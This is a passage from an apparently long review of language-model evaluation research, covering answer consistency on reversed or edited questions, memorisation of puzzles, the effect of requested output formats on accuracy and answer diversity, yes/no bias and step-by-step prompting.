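| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 1.23% |
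| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 2024 | 0.45% |
| GPT-4o (August version) | 2024 | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 2025 | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning | 2025 | 0.04% |

These rates leave out some pairs on which a model failed to flip its answer. Pairs with matching answers count only if their group has an overall lean, so a plain directional test on the same questions would probably report more failures. The counted pairs are fairly stable. When the researchers collected 100 answers per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the counted pairs still qualified.

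Differences between the lowest rates may not mean much, partly because a model can't contradict itself on questions it declines to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with short reasoning gave at least one reply without a clear yes or no for 27% of the questions, compared with 6.5% for the same model with long reasoning. Some questions were also ambiguous. Better filtering had already lowered the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, but a check by hand suggested that about 2% of the remaining pairs were still ambiguous. An ambiguous pair doesn't automatically count as a failure, but most models in the table have rates below 2%, so a few ambiguous questions could change their order.

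Arcuschin and colleagues also consider whether the change in wording merely led models to recall different facts. In about half of the counted pairs (a median of 52% across models), only the facts were inconsistent, as when a model gave the same film two release dates. In a median of 18%, only the argument changed, so recalling different facts can't explain those pairs. These results don't establish whether the written argument produces the answer.

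The direction of the lean varies. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended towards "no", and all but one did so even when the question was logically reversed. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong leanings towards yes in some models and towards no in others. Its scoring rule takes the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is no. A model that always answers yes therefore scores zero, even though it gets half of a balanced set right.

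A model can do well on a reversal test, which pairs opposite questions, and still be biased. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on twenty moral dilemmas with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. A model that says yes to "do you approve?" should say no to "do you oppose?". But each reply combines a verdict, a word and a position in the printed list of options, and a model may favour any of these. Several of the newest models showed almost no bias when Huang compared the paired questions, but his fuller set of variations showed that they favoured a particular verdict.

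A tester can avoid yes-or-no answers by asking for a name. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) compared questions of the form "Which city is larger?" with "Which city is smaller?", where the answer must switch to the other city. Models were generally less accurate when asked for the smaller city. The gap was narrower for larger models and negligible for Qwen3-32B (2025).

### Changing a condition

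Yan and colleagues named their set of problems RoR-Bench, short for "recitation over reasoning". Seventeen people collected simple Chinese puzzles, mostly from blogs and children's puzzle collections. They then changed the wording as little as possible so that the old solution method no longer worked. They were not allowed to change only a number, because models handle such changes well.

Across 158 pairs of text problems, the average score fell by 52 points out of 100 after the edit. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) fell from 86 to 23, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) from 86 to 30, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) from 77 to 27. These drops are too large to be noise. Each model answered every problem five times, and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o marked the answers.

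The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, though. Yan and colleagues picked original problems that leading models could already solve, but did not pick the edited ones that way, so scores were likely to fall somewhat whatever the edit. Problems with no solution account for only a little of the drop. Without the 32 in the edited set, o1 would have scored about 34 instead of 30.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, produce their edits automatically by swapping a problem's answer with one of its numbers. For example, the original problem might be to find how much Ana pays for three pens at $2 each, which is $6. The reversed problem would be to find how many $2 pens she bought for $6. The tester knows the answer is three because the original problem contained it. Gemini 3 Flash (2025) rewrote the problems to read naturally and checked that each had a single answer and did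 not give it away.

The researchers tested 20 open models released between 2023 and 2025, and some scores rose while others fell. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemma 3 12B (2025) rose from 14% to 46%. On AgentCoMa, which mixes arithmetic with common sense, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (2025) fell from 75% to 60.5%. Reversal evidently makes some problems easier and others harder, so a change in the average score is weak evidence of whether answers follow the edit.

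Counting how often the model repeats the old answer is more informative. Zhao and colleagues call this repetition "answer anchoring". In their example, the original answer is 20 and the correct answer to the reversed problem is −1. The model works out that Harry gets 101 feet, subtracts this from 100 and gets −1. It then writes that a number of feet cannot be negative, replaces the calculation with 100 − |−1|, and gives the result as 20.

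The objection to −1 is understandable, since a negative number of feet is an odd answer. But |−1| is 1, so the new calculation gives 99. Nothing in the working leads to 20, which is the answer to the original problem. Zhao and colleagues see this as a possible sign of memorisation, because the model had already reached the right answer before it gave the old one.

Models rarely gave the original answer to a reversed problem. They did so on 2.9% of those from MATH-500, 1.4% from GSM8K, 0.4% from AIME 2025 and 0.2% from AgentCoMa. The highest rate, 5.7%, came from a clumsier form of the GSM8K problems, which left the original question in the text and added a new one after it. A model that gives the original answer there may just be answering the original question.

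### Contradictory questions and problems with no solution

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LASTINGBENCH*, tested models on questions about long passages. GPT-4o (2024) rewrote each question to contradict the original, so that the old answer should no longer be right, but the passage stayed the same. The models were allowed to reply "I don't know" because some of the new questions had no answer. The researchers then counted how often a model still gave the old answer.

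The table gives these rates for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. For comparison, it also gives each model's score on the original questions, on paraphrases of them, and on the original questions without the passage.

| Model | Year | Old answer to contradictory question | Original question | Paraphrase | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 40% | 60% | 63% | 37% |
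| Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 | 37% | 65% | 62% | 27% |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | 34% | 57% | 62% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 19% | 64% | 57% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 18% | 69% | 57% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 13% | 71% | 62% | 39% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on memorised answers. Models could already answer many of the original questions without the passage. But GPT-4o could answer slightly more of them than Claude 3 Haiku, and it gave the old answer after an edit less than half as often. Memorising more answers therefore doesn't necessarily lead a model to repeat more of them after an edit. The passage also still contained the old answer, so a model that overlooked the edit could have copied it from there. If some of GPT-4o's rewritten questions failed to rule out the old answer, the reported rates of old answers are too high.

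The rates were lower on a second set of questions, each with a single document. Claude 3 Haiku gave the old answer in 19% of cases and GPT-4o in 2%.

The best evidence on problems with no solution comes from the 32 in RoR-Bench. One example is the question of which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows on a windy day. The best model on these problems, o1, scored 14%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 3%.

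Yan and colleagues then told the models to take the wording literally and showed them another problem that had no solution. The score for GPT-4.5 (February 2025) rose from 13% to 58%, so it could detect many of these faults when the prompt hinted at one. DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11%.

### Memory, typing errors or difficulty?

A model might answer an edited question wrongly for several reasons. It may have memorised the original problem. It may have treated the edit as a typing error and answered the question that the user seemed to mean, which would often be helpful in everyday use. Or the edited problem may be harder.

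The typing-error objection is serious for RoR-Bench because an edit could be as small as one Chinese character. Yan and colleagues tested the objection by adding a prompt stating that the problems were correct and that the model should "strictly follow the literal meaning". The table shows the effect on some leading models.

| Model | Released | Original | Edited | Edited, with literal-meaning prompt |
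|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | 81.9 | 20.9 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 72.9 | 21.3 | 27.9 |

Across all models, the prompt raised scores on the edited problems by about 5 points, roughly a tenth of the original drop. For o1, it recovered about a fifth of the drop. Silent correction therefore explains some of the failures but probably not most. This assumes that the prompt stops models from correcting the text, which the experiment can't establish.

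The prompt also lowered scores by 3 points on average on the original problems, where there was nothing to correct. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score fell from 82 to 44. In some replies, the models had become too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of fairness and gave no definite answer.

Matched paraphrases test whether a model fails on edited questions simply because the wording changed. In the test by Fang and colleagues, the three models that most often gave the old answer to a contradictory question did about as well on paraphrases as on the originals, so rewording alone does not explain their errors. But on another set of questions, 2WikiMQA, Qwen3-8B's score dropped from 83% to 50% when only the wording changed, which shows why the control is necessary. Fang and colleagues also read this drop as a sign of memorisation, but it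 could equally be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

They also edited the passages themselves, replacing a key fact with one that conflicted with what models had learned, such as changing "Dubai" to "Mars". The edited part of the text no longer contained the old answer. DeepSeek V3's performance on HotpotQA fell by 30% and Claude 3 Haiku's by 27%. Scores fell less when the replacement was random than when it was chosen to conflict with a model's knowledge. This fits the memory explanation better than the careless copying explanation, although a passage about Mars may also be harder to follow.

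If models have memorised old problems, they should show less answer anchoring on new ones. Zhao and colleagues did find this on newer problem sets, but they call their evidence for memorisation suggestive, not conclusive. The sets also differ in ways other than age. For example, an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so a wrong answer is less likely to match the old one by accident than in a primary-school problem whose answer is a small number.

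Difficulty seems to matter more than anchoring in their data. When a model solved the original problem but not the reversed one, it gave the old answer in 0.7% to 3.7% of cases, depending on the dataset and language. On the competition problems, most of the other models failed on the same reversed problems.

A low rate of anchoring does not rule out memorisation, however, because models may have memorised a method instead of an answer. A model that applies the usual formula to a problem with changed conditions gets a wrong answer that differs from the original one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes this in reasoning models, which treated a simple card-guessing problem as a more complicated one with two cards.

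*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic so that models could not rely on memorised answers. Its software generates the problems at the time of the test. A plus sign might mean multiplication, for example, so that 123 + 10 equals 1,230. Models given no explanation and no examples scored at most about 20%, which is the share of problems where the ordinary answer is still right.

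When the prompt stated the new rule, GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 84% and GPT-4o mini (July 2024) scored 71%. When the prompt gave eight examples instead, their scores were 73% and 40%, and models often went back to standard arithmetic. The models can't have failed because they had seen the particular problem before, though their habit of using ordinary arithmetic can still interfere.

The results may also explain why the puzzles in RoR-Bench were so hard. O'Brien and colleagues announced the change in the prompt, while Yan and colleagues hid it in a familiar text. Models seem much better at following an edit stated in the prompt than at detecting an unannounced one.

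### Results from 2026 models

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) reused the idea behind RoR-Bench with newer models and also with people. They took 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed.

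Nine models answered each riddle ten times. They were right on 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the edited ones. The 100 human participants were right on 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the edited ones, so the edited riddles were not harder in general. In 90.8% of the models' errors on the edited riddles, the model had invented a trick where a plain answer would do.

To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the edited version. Difficulty alone would not produce these opposite effects, so they are stronger evidence for memorisation than a fall in the average score.

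All nine models did worse on the edited riddles, but by different amounts. Among the three proprietary models released in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest falls and Gemini 3.1 Pro the smallest, with GPT-5.4 in between. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so the results may understate what they can do with more time. The edited riddles also kept the question "How is this possible?", which invites a clever explanation even when there is nothing to explain.

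Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight recent models on probability problems, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 96% accuracy on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems, where the best result was 84%, from GPT-5.4 (early 2026) with reasoning. When the researchers disguised well-known paradoxes without changing the mathematics, performance dropped by more than 20% on average. They treat that figure as approximate because some of the stronger models recognised the original problem anyway.

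One of their problems reverses the answer to the Monty Hall puzzle. In the classic version, a contestant tries to pick the one door of three that hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it, and the contestant should then switch. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary one.

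The contestant should now stay. If the first choice was the valuable sheep (probability 1/3), the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it was the car (also 1/3), he would do so only half the time, which gives 1/6. If it was the ordinary sheep, he could not have revealed it. The first door therefore hides the valuable sheep with probability

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

and switching wins only one time in three. Several models nevertheless gave the classic answer and recommended switching.

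## Asking for a type of answer: is it given, and is it right?

Whether a reply gives the type of answer the user asked for is separate from whether it is correct. Replies to the question "How many moons does Mars have? Answer with a number." can show all four combinations of the two. Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | "2" | "3" |
| Does not comply | "Phobos and Deimos, so two" | "Phobos" |

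The table counts "Phobos and Deimos, so two" as non-compliant because a program that expects only a number could not use it, although the answer contains a number and a generous reader might accept it.

Scoring programs differ in which replies they accept as a number. A strict parser accepts a reply only if it consists of digits, while a lenient parser looks for a number anywhere in the reply, in digits or words. If the reference answer is "2", strict exact match (EM) accepts only "2".

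| Reply | Strict parser | Lenient parser | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | right | right | right |
| "3" | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| "Phobos and Deimos, so two" | rejected | right | wrong |
| "Phobos" | rejected | no number found | wrong |

The choice of scorer can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a model answers 100 questions of this kind without the instruction, and 80 of its replies are like "Phobos and Deimos, so two" and 20 like "Phobos". With the instruction, 70 are like "2" and 30 like "3". The instruction seems to help a great deal under exact match, where the score rises from 0% to 70%, but seems to do harm under the lenient parser, where it falls from 80% to 70%. The model now always complies but is right less often, which the tester can see only by counting the replies in each cell before and after. The tester should also state two expectations beforehand, that compliance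 will rise and that correctness will not fall by more than a set margin.

Scoring has distorted real results in this way. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how much worse models do at mathematics when they have to write their answers in a set format. When a program extracted the answers, the average loss was 10.1 percentage points. But the program often missed right answers, especially in formatted replies. For example, it rejected "10%" because the reference was "10". When a language model judged whether the two answers were equivalent, the loss shrank to 6.6 points, so about a third of the original loss had come from the scoring.

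### Type, choice and format

Users can ask for a type of answer in at least three ways. They can ask for a semantic type, such as a person or a date. They can offer a closed choice, such as yes or no, or a letter from A to D. They can also specify a surface format, such as a maximum length or JSON. JSON is a notation that labels each piece of data so that other software can read it, as in `{"answer": 2}`.

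A reply can be in the requested format without giving the requested type of answer. `{"person": "1989"}` is valid JSON, but 1989 is not a person. Evidence that a model reliably produces JSON is therefore weak evidence that it will name a person when asked for one. Format is also easier to check, because a short program can tell whether a reply is valid JSON, whereas "Washington" may be a person, a city or a state, depending on the question.

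In 2023, Tan and colleagues asked for answers of particular semantic types but scored only whether the answers were correct. The later experiments described below changed the surface format or the form of a closed choice, and none directly measured whether the answer was of the requested semantic type.

### Checking compliance by program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that made automatic checks of compliance popular. It has about 500 prompts containing 25 kinds of instruction that a program can verify, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword three times. The strict score applies the check to the reply as written. The loose score also passes a reply that would comply without its bold type or without its first or last line, where models often add a remark such as "Sure, here it is".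 Neither score measures the quality of the content, so a nonsensical reply can pass the length check if it is long enough. IFBench, a successor from 2025, has 58 new kinds of instruction to test whether models can follow instructions unlike those in IFEval.

Lee and colleagues report compliance and correctness separately. They asked six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to reply in a data format (JSON or XML) or a notation for laying out documents (Markdown or LaTeX). On average, 55.7% of the replies were valid. Three of the six models produced valid replies about 40% of the time or less, although Lee and colleagues describe the rates as high for most models. The check was strict, and a Markdown reply, for instance, needed two sections with particular headings.

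Developers can also enforce a format through constrained decoding. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among tokens according to their probabilities. Constrained decoding rules out any token that would break the format and rescales the rest:

p′(*t*) = p(*t*) × v(*t*) / Σ p(*u*) × v(*u*)

Here p(*t*) is the model's own probability for token *t*, v(*t*) is 1 if the format allows *t* and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all tokens *u*.

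Constrained decoding fixed most of the format failures, raising the share of valid replies to 92.2%. The rest presumably include replies that reached the length limit before the structure was complete. But enforcing the format did not make the answers more accurate. Lee and colleagues counted right answers whether or not the format was valid, and the share was 55.7% with enforcement, 57.3% without it, and 61.5% when no format was requested.

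### Does requesting a format make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to use formats such as JSON. The structures had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Will Kurt challenged the result in *Say What You Mean*, a post on the blog of dottxt, which makes software for structured output. In his experiments on the same datasets, structure improved the results. His main objection was that the original prompts for free text and for structured replies were not comparable. If one prompt explains the task better than the other, a difference in scores does not measure the effect of the format.

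Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, describe this exchange and report a test with matched prompts. GPT-4o did eight tasks in free text and in three data formats (JSON, XML and YAML). The researchers found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons counted twice, at the 5% and 10% significance levels. Format had a significant effect in two comparisons at the 5% level and three at the 10% level. If format never mattered, chance alone would produce about one at the 5% level and two or three at the 10% level. The effects also went in different directions. JSON lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 96.5% on a task about tracking shuffled objects, while YAML raised it from 94.0% to 97.7% on a task about joining the last letters of words.

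The results give no sign of a general loss in accuracy, but they don't show that format has no effect. On questions about computer operations, accuracy was 25% in free text and 33% in JSON. Even this eight-point difference was not significant (p = 0.18), so a real loss of several points could have gone unnoticed. GPT-4o also scored at least 94% on three of the tasks in free text, which left little room for a format to help. Smaller models were more sensitive to format, with effects in 7 of 24 cases.

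Format may matter more outside reasoning tasks. *Lost in Formatting* (2026) tested information extraction, in which a model picks out facts from a text. It scored models by F1, which combines the share of facts the model found with the share of its findings that were right. In some cases, changing only the output format shifted the F1 score by more than 40%, and no format was consistently best.

### Larger losses in open-weight models

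Lee and colleagues define the "format tax" as the score in free text minus the score in the requested format. They expected no difference, since a format should change only how the answer is presented. In CheckList's terms, they ran an invariance test (INV) on correctness.

Ten models were tested on 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The table shows their average accuracy in free text and how many percentage points it changed when a format was requested and when the format was also enforced.

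| Model | Free text | Requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-weight* | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| *Closed* | | | |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
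| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open-weight models lost accuracy. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of the 144 combinations of open-weight model, task, format and enforcement, and rose significantly in four. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split roughly evenly between gains and losses. Most of the significant losses were in mathematics and the logic puzzles. Few were in the science questions, perhaps partly because there were fewer of those questions.

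Among the closed models, only the oldest, GPT-5 nano, lost accuracy on average when the researchers requested a format without enforcing it. GPT-5.4 nano's average gain came entirely from the logic puzzles, and it lost a point or two on the other tasks. Its collapse under enforcement came from formats other than JSON. Under enforced XML, it often followed the format but filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a promise to solve the problem, instead of the solution.

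For the open-weight models, most of the loss in accuracy came from requesting a format. With the fullest version of the prompt, the request lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6 points. Of the 39 combinations with a significant effect, 36 showed it without enforcement.

A fourth task, writing, had no right answers, so another language model judged the quality of the text. Requesting LaTeX lowered the scores of the five models tested by about 5 to 16 points. The loss remained about the same after the researchers removed the markup, which suggests that the judge wasn't just penalizing the markup itself.

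Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating the reasoning from the formatting. In one method, the model answered in free text and was then asked to reformat its answer. Compared with formatting in one step, this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened two. The other method was to turn on the model's reasoning mode, which improved 43 and worsened 11. Reasoning also raises free-text scores, so the 43 improvements overstate how much of the format's effect it removed. With reasoning on for both, the gap between formatted and free-text answers was mostly within three points. Reasoning did not repair the losses on writing tasks, and it can make models less likely to follow other instructions.

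The two-step method sometimes scored higher than free text, by up to 8 points on the science questions. Copying an answer into a new format can't alone make it right more often, so the second step may have completed unfinished replies or made answers easier for the scoring program to find.

### How much structure, and how much room?

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) proposes that a format does harm only when a model has little capacity to spare. On this view, keeping track of brackets and fields competes with solving the problem, but a model can do both if the problem is easy for it.

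The experiment used 100 hard mathematics problems and a much more demanding JSON structure. The model had to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list every known value, name common mistakes and verify each step. The instructions were 1,774 characters long, compared with 82 for the plain request to think step by step. As a control, Fan also told the model to give the same analysis in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of the extra work. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

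| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's accuracy fell by 36 points with the JSON prompt, but by only 8 with the same demands in prose. Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model, but they allowed replies of up to 8,192 tokens. Fan allowed only 2,048, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached that limit. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, accuracy rose to 84.0% and the loss shrank to 4.7 points. The lower limit therefore caused most of the apparent loss of reasoning ability. GPT-4o mini is better evidence for Fan's explanation, because none of its replies reached the limit and raising it barely helped.

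The size of the structure also matters. In a separate set of runs, Fan compared four versions of the JSON request on the same problems: the answer only, the answer plus a single field for reasoning, separate steps, and the full structure.

| Model | No JSON | Answer only | With reasoning | With steps | Full structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
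| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

A single reasoning field lowered no model's score by more than a point. This helps explain why Yuan and colleagues, who also used one reasoning field and one answer field, found so little effect on GPT-4o. It doesn't explain the losses in open-weight models, which occurred with similarly simple structures.

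GPT-4o fell to 17% when asked only for the answer, in this case because the instruction left it no place to work the problem out. The other models lost much less, possibly because some wrote out their working anyway. Fan's scorer used the last number in a reply if it could not parse the JSON, so it could have credited answers that broke the instruction.

Fan also let models reason freely before writing JSON, which recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. However, the JSON in this version had only three main fields, so the test changed the size of the structure as well as the order. Haiku scored 82%, slightly less than the 86% it reached with the medium-sized structure and no separate reasoning phase, so the simpler structure could account for its whole improvement. GPT-4o mini scored about 10 points higher than with the medium-sized structure, so reasoning first probably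 did help it.

The evidence that stronger models are safe is shaky. Sonnet originally scored 93% on the full-structure test, but it scored 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the test. Fan kept the original figure and attributes the difference to a change in the provider's service, because Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed the same. That may be right, but the score fell by about 30 points in the condition that matters most, so the question remains open.

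It is also unclear whether having to use JSON makes a strong model less accurate on harder problems. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on 133 competition problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it had to use JSON. It lost ten right answers and gained three (p ≈ 0.09). On graduate-level science questions, it lost 17 and gained 9 (p = 0.17). Fan combined the two sets after seeing the results and got p = 0.024, but adding a third, much harder set raised it to 0.17.

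"Capacity" is also difficult to measure independently of the effect it is supposed to explain. Haiku and Sonnet were about equally accurate with the short prompt, but only Haiku did much worse with JSON in the main experiment. On the problems both models solved, Sonnet needed a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665, and Fan suggests that the shorter solutions reflect more spare capacity. But shorter solutions also leave more room under a fixed length limit, and that limit caused most of Haiku's drop in accuracy.

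### Fewer different answers

Asking for a format can change a model's answer even when both answers are correct. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "Name a tree." Oak and willow are equally valid, so scores for compliance and correctness would not show a switch from one to the other.

Parikh put 31 such prompts to each of the 44 models four times, once with an instruction to reply in one word and once with an instruction to reply in JSON. The main measure was surprisal, which is higher when fewer of the other models give the same answer. If a share *q* of the other models' answers are the same, the surprisal is

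−log₂ *q*

so an answer that makes up half of the others' replies scores 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores 2 bits. (Parikh adjusts *q* slightly so that an answer nobody else gave still has a finite score.)

Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in plain text to 1.58 in JSON (p = 0.0002). When Parikh asked the models to pick a word, "serendipity" made up 41% of the plain-text replies and 64% of the JSON replies, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. JSON mostly made already popular answers more popular, and the most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories.

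The models varied widely around this average. Considered individually, only six of the 44 changed significantly, all towards more common answers. DeepSeek V3.2 changed most, from 2.63 bits to 1.32. Some models also began to favour answers that other models did not. In 20 further trials in each format, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in plain text but named it every time in JSON.

Parikh also tested whether any added structure would lower surprisal as JSON did. XML lowered it by about as much. YAML and the table format CSV had no reliable effect, and asking for the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Enforcing the JSON structure as well as requesting it lowered surprisal by only another 0.03 bits, so most of the effect came from the request, as with the accuracy losses in open-weight models.

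Parikh suspects the main cause is that models are often trained to use JSON and XML for operating other software. The experiment cannot confirm this, since Parikh examined only the models' replies. Parikh also used a single wording for each format, so some of the differences may come from the wording. The loss of variety would matter when someone uses a model to collect ideas or simulate survey responses, but not when the task has one right answer.

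In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found a similar narrowing in stories and other open-ended writing. They traced it to the hidden markers that chat software adds to show who is speaking, so it can occur even when the user requests no format.

### Answering "no" without knowing

Asking for a yes or no can also change the answer. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) found in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* that models tend to answer "no" when they lack the knowledge to decide. They tested GPT-4o and three small open-weight models, all from 2024, on questions from seven datasets.

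They first sorted the questions separately for each model, according to whether it knew the answer, believed a wrong answer or did not know. If a dataset consisted of yes-or-no questions, they had the model choose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know" instead of answering yes or no. They kept a question only if the model made the same choice with the options in three different orders. A question therefore counted as unknown if the model chose "I don't know" all three times, which may not always reflect what it had learned.

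The models then answered each question in two forms. One asked for yes or no, and the other offered two full statements with the same meanings. For each form, the researchers calculated

Δ = accuracy when the right answer is no − accuracy when it is yes

A model that leans towards "no" has a positive Δ. To separate a preference for the word "no" from a tendency to reject claims, they took half the difference between the two forms:

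negative bias = ½ × (Δ for yes/no − Δ for statements)

Suppose a model asked for yes or no is right on 80% of the questions whose answer is no and 50% of those whose answer is yes. Then Δ is 0.3. If the figures with full statements are 70% and 60%, Δ is 0.1, and the negative bias is 0.1.

Where the model did not know the answer, the bias was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. It was generally weaker where the model knew the answer or believed a wrong one. Larger models were not necessarily less biased. For example, GPT-4o leaned towards "no" more than Mistral 7B did.

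Labelling the choices "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" reduced the bias and improved the scores in most cases, though not for Mistral. The labels did not change the meaning of the choices, so part of the problem seems to come from having to write the word "no". Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts usually made the bias worse.

Allowing the model to reply "Unanswerable" usually reduced the bias, but it also removed some correct answers. On questions outside GPT-4o's knowledge whose right answer was yes, 62% of its wrong noes became "Unanswerable", but so did 34% of its correct yeses. Qwen2.5 7B used this option far too often, losing 60% of its correct noes on questions within its knowledge.

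A lean towards "no" can also make a model seem better informed than it is. If the correct answer to 80% of the questions in a set is "no", a model that knows nothing about them and answers "no" 70% of the time will be right on 62%. An instruction that strengthened the lean would raise the score further without adding any knowledge, unless the tester scored the "yes" questions and the "no" questions separately.

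## Asking for step-by-step reasoning: does the answer improve?

A user who adds "Think step by step" to a question usually expects three things:

- The model writes intermediate steps before its answer.
- The answer is more likely to be right.
- The answer is more likely to be right because of the steps.

Each expectation needs its own test. A tester can check that the model wrote steps just by reading the reply. Checking accuracy requires the right answers and a second set of replies written without the instruction. To find out whether the steps caused an improvement, the tester has to alter them and see whether the answer changes.

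### Does the model write steps?

Models have not always written out their reasoning when asked. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) added "Let's think step-by-step" to questions that GPT-4 had to answer with a score. GPT-4 sometimes gave reasons before the score, sometimes after it, and sometimes not at all. Reasons given after the score can't have influenced it, because GPT-4 writes its replies from beginning to end. When told more firmly to give reasons before the score, GPT-4 did so, but its scores were still worse than when it wasn't asked for reasoning.

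The opposite problem is that a model may write out steps without being asked, so the instruction changes little. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tested this on 250 questions from GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. The model never wrote reasoning when told to give only the answer, and always did when told to think step by step. But it also wrote reasoning in 96.4% of its replies when the prompt only specified how to word the final sentence. Their median length was 277 tokens, compared with 284 for the step-by-step replies.

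Better-looking reasoning steps do not guarantee better answers either. *Beyond Accuracy: A Diagnostic Benchmark for Hypothesis-Driven Experiment Planning in LLM Agents* (2026) explicitly told nine models to reason in four steps, and scores for the predictions in their written reasoning rose in all nine. The results were too imprecise to show whether the models' final answers became more accurate, or whether this prompt and the one it was compared with worked equally well.

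### The control prompts of 2022

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) made the phrase "Let's think step by step" famous. The researchers placed it at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. They then gave the model its reasoning back, followed by a second prompt such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the next number as its answer.

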